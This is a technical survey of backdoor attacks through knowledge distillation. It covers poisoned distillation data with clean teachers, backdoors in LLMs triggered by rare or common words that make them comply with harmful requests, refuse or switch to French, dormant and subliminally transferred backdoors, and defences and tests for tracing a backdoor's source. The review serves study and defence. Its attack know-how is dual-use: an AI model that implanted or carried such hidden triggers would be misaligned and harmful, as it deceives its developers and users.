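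In their most informative experiment, they raised λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and compared two kinds of poison. One was ordinary poison, with the trigger pasted onto unaltered source pictures and the labels changed. The other used pictures that the teacher misclassified. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary poison's attack success rate fell from more than 80% at low λ to almost zero at λ = 1, while the rate for the misclassified pictures stayed above 70% at every λ. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

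This is good evidence for the mechanism, because both attacks used the same trigger and number of poisoned pictures, and the difference appears where the teacher has most influence, as the gradient calculation predicts. The near-zero result at λ = 1 also supports the assumption that the trigger does not affect the teacher, which Ma and colleagues infer from the fact that the test pictures contain no adversarial changes. A student that learns only from the teacher's outputs on patched pictures would copy any reaction to the patch, and this one did not learn the target answer.

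Developers who choose a high λ get strong protection against an attacker who only pastes in a trigger and relabels the data, but no comparable protection against one who takes the teacher into account. Clean accuracy also rose with λ under both attacks.

### Some manipulations barely work

The λ experiment used PGD, which alters a picture in many small steps that follow the teacher's gradients. Ma and colleagues also tried 14 other ways of making the teacher misclassify CIFAR-10 pictures, with very different results. The table shows seven of the 15 methods and a student distilled from clean data.

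| Manipulation | Attack success, λ = 0.5 | Attack success, λ = 1 | Clean accuracy, λ = 0.5 | Clean accuracy, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99% | 99% | 79% | 81% |
| PGD with a limit on total change (L2) | 91% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| OnePixel | 82% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| FGSM (a single gradient step) | 68% | 24% | 70% | 82% |
| Pixle | 45% | 24% | 61% | 61% |
| CW (searches for a very small change) | 13% | 6% | 78% | 82% |
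| RFGSM (FGSM with a random start) | 7% | 100% | 75% | 78% |
| None (clean data) | 4% | 3% | 74% | 77% |

Seven of the 15 methods give more than 90% success at both values of λ, although Ma and colleagues conclude that most do. Those seven are a serious threat, but success with CW at λ = 1 is only three points higher than with the clean student. OnePixel and Pixle also damaged the student. With Pixle, its clean accuracy was 13 to 16 points below the clean student's, which would fail the accuracy condition at a tolerance of 0.1.

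Ma and colleagues' explanation is that methods limiting the largest change to any single pixel value tend to work better than those limiting the total change or the number of altered pixels. This fits PGD and CW, but the kind of limit can't be the whole explanation. The version of PGD that limits the total change still reached 91% and 81%, while plain FGSM, which limits the largest change, reached only 68% and 24%.

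The teacher's confidence may also matter for CW, which looks for a very small change and may stop when "frog" is only just the teacher's top class. If the teacher's probability for "frog" is 0.55 instead of 0.95, then at λ = 1 and temperature 1 the gradient in the worked example shrinks from −0.45 to −0.05, so training moves the student only weakly towards "frog". Low confidence explains the result at λ = 0.5 less well, because the label is still "frog" and the gradient would be −0.275. The student may have fitted those pictures by using something other than the square. Testing it on manipulated deer without the square would help to show whether it did.

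The RFGSM result is harder to explain. It jumped from 7% at λ = 0.5 to 100% at λ = 1, even though the label and the teacher should both favour "frog" at λ = 0.5. Ma and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to the balance between the two terms, but it could also be chance. The figures are averages over the last 30 of 50 passes through the training data, and the reported spread covers only variation across those passes. Training several students from different random weights would show whether the jump is real.

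### How much poison, and how large a student

Ma and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 10% to 100% on CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.5, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. The attack success rate rose from about 75% to more than 95%, with most of the gain coming before the poisoning rate reached 60%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 75% throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed the backdoor.

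The percentages refer to one class, which has 5,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, so 10% means 500 poisoned pictures, or about 1% of the dataset. The default of 100% means 5,000, or about 9% of the dataset after they are added. (The first version of the paper counts the rate within the target class and the revised version within the source class, but the two classes are the same size.) In CIFAR-100 a class has 500 training pictures, so the attacker supplied only 500 at the default rate. The success rate there was more than 70%, fairly close to the 75% that 500 pictures achieved on CIFAR-10.

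The experiment tested no poisoning rate below 10%, so the smallest number of poisoned pictures that would work is still unknown. Someone who contributes to a public collection could easily add five hundred, but poisoning 1% of a collection with millions of pictures would be much harder. The risk to large collections therefore depends on whether the attack needs a certain number of poisoned pictures or a certain share.

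Shrinking the student weakened the backdoor only slightly in tests by Ma and colleagues, even though a smaller student has less capacity for anything beyond its main task. They tested eight student sizes, from 11.17 million parameters, about the size of the teacher, down to 3.01 million. From the largest student to the smallest, the attack success rate fell from over 95% to just above 90% at λ = 1, and from about 94% to 89% at λ = 0.5.

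Ma and colleagues suggest that small students struggle to learn the main task and the backdoor together. If so, clean accuracy might also fall in smaller students, but it stayed near 62% at every size. The other CIFAR-10 experiments reached 75%, and one known difference is that they used a temperature of 5 instead of 1. Because accuracy was so low at every size, this experiment is weak evidence of how size affects well-trained students.

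### From a convolutional teacher to a transformer

The revised version of the paper adds transformers to the Chihuahua experiment. DeiT-Tiny students learned from either a ResNet-18 or a larger transformer, DeiT-Small. The attacker used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of a requested class, to produce images partway between Chihuahua and Egyptian cat. This replaced making small changes to the pixels. Ma and colleagues kept the images that still looked like dogs to a person but the teacher classified as cats.

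The poison added 59 to 73 percentage points to the share of patched Chihuahuas that the transformer students classified as cats. Pictures selected because they mislead a ResNet can backdoor a transformer, so giving the student a different architecture from the teacher is not a defence. This makes sense if the backdoor reaches the student through the teacher's outputs, which any architecture can learn from.

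It is unclear whether the student in this experiment was pretrained. In the description of the attack, the student starts from random weights, but the description of the ImageNet data refers to a pretrained teacher and student. A pretrained student would already share some of the teacher's mistakes, perhaps including the confusion between Chihuahuas and cats, and might be easier to backdoor.

### How far the evidence goes

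The experiments show that a student can acquire a backdoor even when its teacher is clean, but they provide much weaker evidence of how often such an attack would succeed in practice.

One reason is that each dataset has a single source class and a single target class. The paper gives deer and frog as the pair for both CIFAR datasets, but CIFAR-100 has neither class, so its pair must be different. For ImageNet, Ma and colleagues chose Chihuahuas and Egyptian cats because pictures partway between two kinds of small pet look natural. An attacker who wanted trucks to become teapots might find it harder to make convincing pictures. When Connor and Emanuele distorted the poisoned pictures only slightly, the backdoor's strength varied widely between target classes and was weak for automobiles and ships. A single pair could therefore be an easy case or a hard one.

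The low accuracy of the CIFAR-10 students is another concern. The distilled student in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* reached 92.5%, and Connor and Emanuele's models reached about 90% with only 250 labelled pictures. A developer who got 75% would probably keep training or change the settings. More training might strengthen the backdoor, or it might give the student better features of deer that compete with the square. Somewhat oddly, a student with PGD poison was also 4 to 5 points more accurate than one with none. The additional pictures may have helped, or the gap may be variation between runs, in which case small differences in the table mean little.

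The attacker also needs considerable access to the teacher. Checking that the teacher outputs "frog" requires at least querying it, and methods such as PGD normally need its gradients, and therefore its weights. This is realistic when the teacher is a public model, like the pretrained ResNet-18 in the ImageNet experiment. If the teacher is private, the attacker would have to make the pictures using a substitute model and hope that they also mislead the real teacher.

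Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, show how much this access can matter. They retested DeHiB, an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning that also combines a fixed trigger with pictures altered so that a model will give them the target label. They put 100 poisoned pictures into CIFAR-10 and trained with five methods. The attack success rate was between 11% and 36% when the attacker knew the victim's labelled data, and about 1% otherwise.

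Shejwalkar and colleagues blame data augmentation, the random cropping, covering and recolouring of pictures during training. Adversarial changes are fragile, so after augmentation the model no longer gave the poisoned pictures the target label, and the trigger appeared with several labels. The small number of pictures is probably not the main reason, because another of their attacks exceeded 80% on CIFAR-10 with the same number.

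Something similar could happen in distillation if the teacher labels the augmented pictures. The teacher might then classify a poisoned picture of a deer as a deer again, which would restore the protection from the first calculation. But DeHiB had to mislead a model that was still learning, whereas Ma and colleagues could check every picture against a finished teacher. The pictures from BigGAN may also survive augmentation better than tiny pixel changes do. Only a test on this attack could show how much protection augmentation gives.

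Finally, Ma and colleagues did not test any defence, so the 99% success rate applies to attacks on developers who take no precautions. They argue that comparing labels with the teacher's answers may miss the poisoned pictures, because the labels on those pictures match the teacher's answers, and they suggest other ways to screen the data.

### Related work in 2026

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the clean-teacher attack by early December 2026. Most new work on backdoors and distillation starts from a compromised teacher. Fu and colleagues study on-policy distillation from a compromised third-party teacher that the user cannot easily verify. The attacker needs no control over the student's training and supplies no malicious labels, although a very small part of the distillation data may contain the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) assumes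 that the attacker trains the teacher and the victim distils it on clean pictures, so the backdoor reaches the student only if the trigger occurs naturally in those pictures.

The most relevant new evidence comes from language models. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (*Inherited or Learned?*, 2026) also use backdoored teachers, but they train some students without a teacher, which corresponds to λ = 0. The trigger is the rare string "tq" and the target behaviour is a fixed refusal. These students trained on 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained the trigger and were paired with the refusal. The rest were paired with ordinary responses written by people.

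When "tq" always came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the data alone. Their selectivity was 0.89 and 0.77, almost as high as with a backdoored teacher (0.91 and 0.81). The smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, did not learn it (0.01). When "tq" appeared at random places in the prompt, none of the three learned much without a teacher, and the highest selectivity was 0.10. This is consistent with the explanation for the white square, which also stays in one place: a student picks up a cue more easily when it looks the same in every poisoned example.

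These results confirm that a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to implant a backdoor without a backdoored teacher, but they do not show what a clean teacher would do. In the distillation experiments of Sumit and colleagues, the teacher writes the responses, and a clean teacher would normally answer a harmless prompt that ends in "tq". The 150 refusals would then be missing from the data, just as a clean teacher's outputs contradict the label "frog" on an ordinary image of a deer with the patch.

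## Checking whether the backdoor came through the teacher

Ma and colleagues showed that poisoned distillation data can give a student a backdoor even when the teacher is clean. But many developers distil from a model that somebody else trained, and that model may already have a backdoor. If a suspect student reacts to a trigger, the tester needs to find out whether the backdoor came through the teacher. Otherwise the developer might replace the data, distil again from the same teacher and get the same backdoor.

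The table lists the main ways a teacher can be the source of the backdoor. The last column applies if the tester knows the trigger and tries it on the teacher.

| How the backdoor reaches the student | What the attacker must control | Would testing the teacher show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The distillation data contain the trigger, and the teacher reacts to it | The teacher's training and a few of the inputs | Yes |
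| The student copies the teacher's layers | The teacher's training | Not if the target is a class that only the student has |
| The attacker trained the backdoor to survive distillation on clean data | The teacher's training | Yes |
| The trigger consists of words or patterns that are common in clean data | The teacher's training, helped by a good guess at the distillation data | Yes |
| The developer has no real data and distils on synthetic inputs | The teacher's training | Yes |
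| The backdoor is dormant in the teacher | The teacher's training | No |
| The teacher answers normally but gives the target behaviour a raised probability | The teacher's training | Only if the tester looks at its probabilities |
| The teacher generates unrelated data for a student with the same base model | The teacher's training | Yes |

### Why most early backdoors died in distillation

A student distilled on data without the trigger isn't trained on a backdoored teacher's response to it, so the student may not inherit the backdoor. This happened with a student in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* found the same with four older image attacks on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 teachers gave the target answer for at least 97.7% of triggered pictures, and their ResNet-18 students did so for at most 0.8%. With a BadNets patch, the rate was 99.1% for the teacher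 and 0.1% for the student.

Language models behave similarly. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled each of six backdoored Llama 2 models from earlier research into a clean Llama 2, using a public set of instructions. The backdoors made the teachers comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of requests and the students with at most 5.7%. The trigger did not raise compliance in three of the students, and raised it by at most 3 percentage points in the other three. Four of the teachers had weak backdoors that worked less than a quarter of the time, so they provide little evidence about whether backdoors survive distillation. The strongest teacher provides the most evidence, and its student complied with only 2% of triggered requests.

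The triggers appeared in roughly 1% or fewer of the instructions. Attackers normally choose rare triggers so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, but this also means the student is trained on few, if any, of the teacher's responses to them.

Distillation on clean data therefore removes many backdoors as a side effect. This protection depends on the data not containing the trigger and on the teacher's outputs for other inputs carrying no trace of it. The attacks that survive break one of these conditions or pass the teacher's weights on to the student.

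### Copied layers and backdoors trained to survive

In the transfer-learning attack of Yao and colleagues (2019), the student inherits the backdoor with the teacher's weights, without training on any triggered examples. The attacker can also aim the backdoor at a class that the teacher does not have. The teacher then cannot output that class, and the backdoor becomes active only when the student's owner adds it. A student that starts from random weights avoids this problem, but a student that starts from some of the teacher's layers is still exposed, even if the rest of its training is distillation.

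Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, were the first to train a backdoor specifically to survive distillation, using a stand-in student to simulate what the victim would do. When Wang and Zhao reran this attack, ADBA, its trigger also fooled clean CIFAR-10 models. Wang and Zhao then weakened the trigger until it had no effect on a clean teacher. The backdoored teacher gave the target answer for only 8% of pictures with the weakened trigger, and its students did so for 7% to 19%. Most of the attack's success in the rerun therefore came from a pattern that fools ordinary classifiers. Wang and Zhao wrote their own version because the original code was not public, so the original may work better.

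Their own attack, BackWeak, is better evidence that a real backdoor can survive distillation. In one test the trigger was a 5-by-5-pixel white patch, similar to the one in the running example. The patch raised a clean teacher's probability for the target class by only 0.6 percentage points. After the attack, the teacher gave the target answer for 98.5% of patched CIFAR-10 pictures, and students distilled on clean pictures did so for 75% to 91%, depending on the distillation method. The attacker and the victim used separate halves of the training set.

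Backdoors triggered by this kind of patch did not survive distillation in the ImageNet tests, so the shape of the trigger does not determine whether a backdoor survives. How the teacher learned the backdoor seems to matter more. In another of Wang and Zhao's experiments, a teacher that learned the backdoor in large steps reacted to every triggered picture, but its student reacted to only 4%. When the teacher learned in much smaller steps, the student reacted to 97%. They suppose that a quickly learned backdoor stays separate from the main task, while a slowly learned one also slightly shifts the teacher's outputs on clean pictures, and the student copies that shift. If they are right, a developer can check every picture in the distillation data and still pass the backdoor on to the student.

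Testing the teacher helps because it reacts strongly to the trigger. Its clean accuracy is weaker evidence of the backdoor, since it fell from 90.6% before the attack to 88.0% for the teacher with the white patch.

### Triggers made of ordinary words and patterns

De Muri and colleagues also built triggers from three words that each occur often in the distillation data but rarely together. The teacher shows the target behaviour when all three are present. A single word shifts its probabilities only slightly toward that behaviour, so the text it generates during distillation looks normal. Repeated training on these small shifts teaches the student to associate the words with the target behaviour.

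To test this explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every instruction that contained any of the three words, then gradually put them back. The student's backdoor grew stronger as they restored more instructions. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words, which are far more common than those with two or three.

The table shows how the students behaved with two target behaviours: complying with harmful requests and answering in French.

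| Teacher and student | Target behaviour | False trigger rate | Attack success rate | Conditional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | Harmful answer | 45.3% | 63.3% | 18.0 |
| Llama 2, Llama 2 | Harmful answer | 5.1% | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| Llama 2, Mistral | Harmful answer | 21.1% | 20.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen, Qwen | French | 1.7% | 49.7% | 48.0 |
| Llama 2, Llama 2 | French | 1.9% | 62.8% | 60.9 |
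| Llama 2, Mistral | French | 3.3% | 68.6% | 65.3 |

The Qwen student has the highest attack success rate for harmful answers, but it complies with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger. The Mistral student has no backdoor for harmful answers, but it became less safe in general. The French results are much clearer, perhaps because a student almost never answers an English prompt in French for any reason other than the backdoor.

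The attacker has to guess which data the developer will use for distillation. When the trigger was chosen for Alpaca, a general set of instructions, the attack worked on 24% of harmful requests if a Llama 3 student learned from Alpaca, but on only 8% to 9% if it learned from real conversations or programming tasks. Students of a clean teacher complied with about 10%. Choosing triggers for all three datasets raised the success rate to 60% for real conversations and 37% for programming tasks, but lowered it to 17% for Alpaca. The 2026 conference version of *Pay Attention to the Triggers* concludes that partial knowledge of the data is often enough. An unusual choice of data may therefore help the developer, but it is not a dependable defence.

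*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* describes the same kind of attack on image models. The trigger is a pattern that already occurs in ordinary photographs, such as a common texture in one corner. The attacker trains the teacher to link this pattern to the target class, and the student learns the link from clean photographs that happen to contain it. On ImageNet, the students assigned 94.8% to 99.0% of triggered photographs to the target class. The backdoor also survived distillation on a different set of photographs. It disappeared when the distillation data left out the target class, probably because the student then never learned to predict that class.

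Counting how often the teacher predicts each class on clean pictures is a quick first check for this kind of backdoor, and it should work even for someone who doesn't know the trigger. The attacker picked patterns that occur in 3% or 5% of pictures and relabelled those pictures as the target class, so a teacher that learned these labels will predict that class for about the same share of clean pictures. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a good classifier predicts each one about 0.1% of the time. The drop in accuracy fits this calculation, with the ResNet-50 teachers scoring 74.6% with the 3% pattern and 73.1% with the 5% pattern, compared with 76.7% for a clean one.

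In data-free distillation, the developer has none of the original data and uses synthetic or unrelated inputs instead. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* that backdoors can reach the student this way. One reason is that developers often generate synthetic pictures by searching for inputs that the teacher classifies confidently. With a backdoored teacher, this search can produce something like the trigger, which the developer then adds to the data without any help from the attacker.

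### Teachers that pass their own test

In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen and colleagues trained teachers with dormant backdoors, which hardly affect the teacher but become active in students distilled from it on clean data. They tested three student architectures and three forms of distillation.

| Pictures | Teacher reacts to the trigger | Students react to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 77% to 99.9% |
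| 50 ImageNet classes | 2.1% | 53% to 92% |

Two standard detectors also failed to find the backdoor in the CIFAR-10 teachers. A developer could therefore try the exact trigger on the teacher, find nothing, distil on clean data and still get a backdoored student. Testing the student is necessary even when the teacher's result is clean.

Wang and Zhao doubt that these are real backdoors. They suspect that the trigger is a universal perturbation, which fools clean classifiers too, and that the attack mostly teaches the teacher to resist it. The students would react because they have not learned the same resistance. In a simplified version of the attack, the trigger fooled the students on more than half of the pictures only when it was strong enough to raise a clean teacher's probability for the target class by 88 percentage points. With a trigger that hardly affected clean models, the students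 reacted to about 2% of pictures.

The simplified version leaves out an important part of the original method, so it cannot settle the question, but Chen and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. When they used the full method with a fixed white patch, the students reacted to only 1% to 2% of CIFAR-10 pictures, so a dormant backdoor is an unlikely explanation for a student that reacts to a plain white square. The dispute changes little for the people who rely on the student, because an attacker can control its answers either way.

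### Using more reference students to find the source

Dormant backdoors also complicate the comparison with a clean reference student. The reference student learns from the same teacher, so it will probably have the same backdoor, and the suspect will look no worse by comparison. The tester can solve this by training another model with the suspect's architecture on the trusted data, using ordinary labels and no teacher. Comparing the three models then suggests where the backdoor came from.

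| Teacher reacts | Reference student reacts | Model trained without the teacher reacts | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The suspect's distillation data |
| Yes | No | No | The teacher, through triggered inputs in the data, or the data alone |
| Yes | Yes | No | The teacher, even with clean data |
| No | Yes | No | A dormant backdoor in the teacher |
| No | Yes | Yes | A universal perturbation that the teacher resists |
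| Yes | Yes | Yes | A universal perturbation or a natural trigger |

The tester can distinguish between the two possibilities left open by the second row by training a student on the suspect data without the teacher, as Sumit and colleagues did for language models. Their Llama and Gemma students could learn the backdoor without a teacher, so replacing the teacher would have achieved little. The Qwen student needed the teacher, which contributed mostly through the text it wrote.

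These comparisons work only if the trusted data are clean and similar enough to the suspect's data. A trigger made of common words might not reach the reference student if those words are rare in the trusted data. The result would then fall in the second row, even though the suspect's own data contained nothing unusual.

### When the teacher scores the student's own answers

Older ways of distilling a language model train the student on text the teacher has already written. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own responses, and the student keeps writing new ones as its weights change. In November 2026, Fu and colleagues found that backdoors passed to the student more easily with this method than with older ones, although it might seem safer because a student that starts out safe would write safe responses and never have to imitate a harmful one. Their teachers complied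 with harmful requests when the prompt contained a particular uncommon word. In the main comparison, 2% of the student's training prompts contained that word, and the attacker supplied no responses to them. Teacher and student were both Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method | Who wrote the text | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Conditional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation (reverse KL) | Student | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 |
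| Ordinary KL | Teacher | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 |
| Imitating the text only | Teacher | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 |
| Reverse KL | Teacher | 53.3% | 16.7% | 36.7 |

The first and last methods use the same loss but differ in who wrote the text, so learning from its own responses seems to make the student more vulnerable. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the false trigger rate for on-policy distillation varied by almost 14 points between runs. The basic effect is more general, with between 32% and 72% of attacks succeeding across four pairs of models when only 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger. It also appeared with other target behaviours, such as giving a wrong label or writing in a particular style.

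*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* starts from a teacher that is safe on ordinary prompts but has a backdoor. Poisoning 3% of the data gave an attack success rate of up to 70%. Ten poisoned samples were enough to reach 67% after 16 passes through the data. A low poisoning rate therefore doesn't protect against the backdoor if training repeats the same prompts many times.

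### Tracing the backdoor to the teacher's probabilities

Fu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor reaches the student only when the student happens to write a harmful response and the teacher reinforces it. They deleted all harmful responses before the teacher scored them. The backdoor still grew stronger as more prompts contained the trigger, so it must also pass through the teacher's scores on harmless text.

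They then changed the scores directly. For each triggered prompt they made a clean prompt with the same meaning, and took the teacher's log-probabilities for the next token in both cases, ℓ_T with the trigger and ℓ_C without. These can be split into a shared part and a difference:

M = (ℓ_C + ℓ_T)/2 and Δ = (ℓ_C − ℓ_T)/2

In the first intervention, the student learned from M alone, rescaled to give probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the teacher has only two possible next tokens, one that begins a harmful answer and one that begins a refusal. It gives the harmful token a probability of 0.90 with the trigger and 0.01 without it. Averaging the logarithms and rescaling gives about 0.23 for both prompts. This target doesn't train the student to treat the two prompts differently, but it still makes harmful answers more likely than they should be.

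This reduced the conditional gap to nearly zero across all four pairs of models. Fu and colleagues' second intervention kept the size of the difference but swapped its direction for half of the pairs, so that the trigger no longer predicted which way the probabilities moved. The gap shrank again and in some cases reversed. Because these experiments changed only the teacher's probabilities, they are strong evidence that the student learns the trigger from consistent differences between those probabilities.

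### Difference-gated distillation

Fu and colleagues turned this finding into a defence, difference-gated distillation, which works as follows:

1. Find the uncommon words in each prompt, replace them with other expressions and check that the meaning stays the same.
2. Let the student respond to the original prompt.
3. At each position in the response, compute the teacher's probabilities twice, once with the original prompt and once with the rewritten one.
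4. Measure how far apart the two sets are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they match.
5. If the divergence is above a threshold, train the student on the probabilities from the rewritten prompt. Otherwise use the original ones.

The best threshold was about 0.0025. Lower values harmed the student's normal performance, and higher values let more of the backdoor through. The table compares the defence with four older ones on the same pair of Llama models.

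| Defence | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Conditional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 |
| Difference-gated distillation | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 |
| ONION (removes odd words from prompts) | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.2 |
| Fine-mixing (mixes in clean weights) | 40.8% | 23.3% | 17.5 |
| Fine-pruning (removes neurons, then retrains) | 50.8% | 25.0% | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 55.0% | 31.7% | 23.3 |

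Difference-gated distillation gives a better model overall than ONION. ONION leaves a slightly smaller conditional gap, but its student complies with far more harmful requests, with or without the trigger.

The defence is weakest in its first step, which assumes that the trigger is an uncommon word. De Muri and colleagues built their triggers from common words, which the defence would leave in place. Both sets of probabilities would then contain the same bias, and the divergence would stay low. The defence also needs a second run of the teacher on every response. A tester could make the same comparison on a teacher before distillation, since a large change in its probabilities after a harmless change of wording is suspicious.

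### Sudden backdoors in models that read images

In a companion paper, also from November 2026, Fu and colleagues studied on-policy distillation of vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. The trigger was a faint texture in the image, and the target behaviour was refusal. The backdoor appeared suddenly as they increased the share of triggered images. In one LLaVA student, no attacks succeeded when the share was 5% or less, 4% succeeded at 7.5%, and 99% succeeded at 10%. All six model pairs had such a threshold, although its position varied.

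Their explanation starts from how strongly training pushes the student towards refusing at a given point in a response. If p is the student's probability of refusing and z = ln(p/(1 − p)), then

push = p(1 − p)(h − z)

where h depends mainly on the teacher's probability of refusing. Suppose the teacher refuses with a probability of 0.9 and the two models otherwise agree, so that h is about 2.2. At p = 0.001 the push is only 0.009. At p = 0.1 it is 0.40, more than 40 times stronger. A student that almost never refuses therefore learns very slowly at first, and then much faster once refusals become a little more likely. It also begins to write refusals of its own, which brings in more of the teacher's scores on such text.

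Older methods avoid the slow start because they train directly on the teacher's refusals. In these experiments the resulting backdoors appeared earlier and grew gradually, so on-policy distillation seems to be safer below the threshold, though not above it.

The threshold makes some ordinary tests misleading. At a share of 7.5%, one Qwen student had an average attack success rate of 66.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 57.6 points, so one run must have ended near zero and the other two near 100%. A developer who saw only the run near zero could easily conclude that the data were harmless. Testing halfway through training can also miss the backdoor, because the rate can stay low for many steps before rising to nearly 100%, so the tester needs to examine the finished student.

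Removing refusals from the student's responses did not help much here either, as between 78% and 99.7% of attacks still succeeded. Comparing only the teacher's ten most probable tokens during training, a common way to save computation, made the behaviour less selective. A share of 2.5% was then enough to make a student refuse every triggered image, but the student also refused every clean image.

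Fu and colleagues also made a teacher that answers triggered images normally but assigns refusals a higher probability than usual. Its students acquired a weaker backdoor even when no triggered images had been added to their data. The cause is not yet clear, though Fu and colleagues had hoped that ordinary photographs would contain enough of the trigger's texture to raise the probability of refusal. This is a reason for testers to record the teacher's probabilities for the target behaviour as well as its answers.

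### A backdoor in lists of numbers

A teacher can sometimes pass on a trait through data unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Beyond Owls* (October 2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues showed that this can happen with a backdoor. They trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when a prompt mentioned a female name and in English otherwise. They then had the teachers continue lists of numbers, and trained students with the same base model on these lists. The students' training data contained no names or French.

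| Prompt | Teachers answer in French | Students answer in French |
|---|---|---|
| Female name from the teacher's training | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Other female name | 95.1% | 20.2% |
| Male name | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No name | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The transfer was incomplete, with rates from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students. But French never appeared after male names, which shows that the students had learned the condition as well as the language.

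Each student trained 16 times on about 90,000 lists of numbers and the teacher's next-token probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues had selected from a larger set the lists that were most typical of the teacher. Another student trained on 4.5 million lists using only the numbers. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million lists, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training.

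Whether the backdoor transfers also depends on the training method. These students were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that the backdoor did not transfer at any learning rate when training updated the model's own weights, even though the students matched the teacher's outputs on the lists just as well. That result comes from a single run per setting, but it suggests that ordinary full training may often prevent the transfer.

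Testing the teacher would reveal this backdoor, and so would testing the student on prompts with names, but searching the lists for triggers or French text would not. The transfer also appears to require a shared base model. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to transfer letter-counting skill from a Qwen teacher to a student from a different family, Nemotron, the student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control student. They did not repeat this test with the backdoor. Subliminal learning is an unlikely source of the backdoor in the white-square example, because the student starts from random weights and shares no base model with its teacher.

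## Measuring how student and teacher behave differently

A tester first needs a candidate trigger, such as the white square or an odd string from the training prompts, and has to search for one if none is known. The next step is to measure how the trigger changes each model's behavior. Counting how often the student and teacher agree on ordinary inputs is simpler, but it provides very little evidence about backdoors.

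### Why agreement on clean inputs is weak evidence

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled a small ResNet into a second network of the same design, using CIFAR-100. The student could have matched its teacher exactly by learning the same weights, but the two models gave the same most probable class on only about 77% of test inputs, a measure called top-1 agreement. Stanton and colleagues mainly blame the training process, which settles on different weights even when a perfect match exists. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%.

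Agreement is also a poor sign of whether the student learned from the teacher at all. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The student disagreed with its teacher on 23.5% of test images, while a ResNet-18 trained without the teacher disagreed on 26.4%. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of the dataset, the figures were 49.7% and 49.8%. A third TinyImageNet student learned from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability, and it disagreed with the real teacher on 49.3% of images, slightly less than either of the others.

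Much of the agreement between student and teacher follows from their accuracy. If two unrelated models are right on 75% and 95% of inputs, both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 70%. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that distilling a small language model trained on Shakespeare raised agreement by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only a little over 2 points where it was right.

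A disagreement rate of 23.5% on a test set of 10,000 pictures means 2,350 disagreements. If 20 of those pictures happened to contain something like the trigger, nobody would notice them among the rest. Even perfect agreement would not rule out a backdoor, because an ordinary test set normally contains no triggered inputs. Sumit and colleagues' Llama students that learned to refuse prompts ending in "tq" refused 97% of them, but gave the same refusal to only 0.1% of unmodified prompts.

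### The test, step by step

The tester therefore has to change the inputs and see how each model responds:

1. Choose a few hundred clean inputs that do not already belong to the target class.
2. Make three versions of each input: one unchanged, one with the trigger, and one with a control pattern of the same size in the same place. Use several different control patterns.
3. Run the suspect student, the teacher and the clean reference student on every version, with the same settings.
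4. Count how often each model shows the target behaviour on each version.
5. Repeat the test with the trigger and the controls in other positions.

The table continues the example of the 200 deer pictures, again with invented counts. The controls are six other 3-by-3-pixel squares, such as a grey one and a striped one.

| Version of the 200 deer pictures | Suspect answers "frog" | Teacher answers "frog" | Reference answers "frog" |
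|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| White square, bottom right | 190 | 3 | 8 |
| Control squares, bottom right (average of six) | 14 | 3 | 8 |
| White square, top left | 22 | 3 | 7 |

With six controls, a model's selectivity is

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆)/6

where A is the attack success rate and each C is the rate for one control. The suspect's selectivity is 0.95 − 0.07 = 0.88, and the other two models have a selectivity of zero. The suspect has learned something about this particular square that neither its teacher nor the reference student has.

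The moved square belongs in a separate row from the controls. A high rate for the moved square would mean the backdoor works in more than one place, while a high rate on the controls would point to general fragility.

Using the same pictures throughout keeps a few difficult ones from favouring one model over another. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can draw 200 pictures at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the selectivity. After repeating this 2,000 times, the tester can take the middle 95% of the results as an approximate confidence interval. All versions of a picture must stay together in each draw. Sumit and colleagues did this with their prompts.

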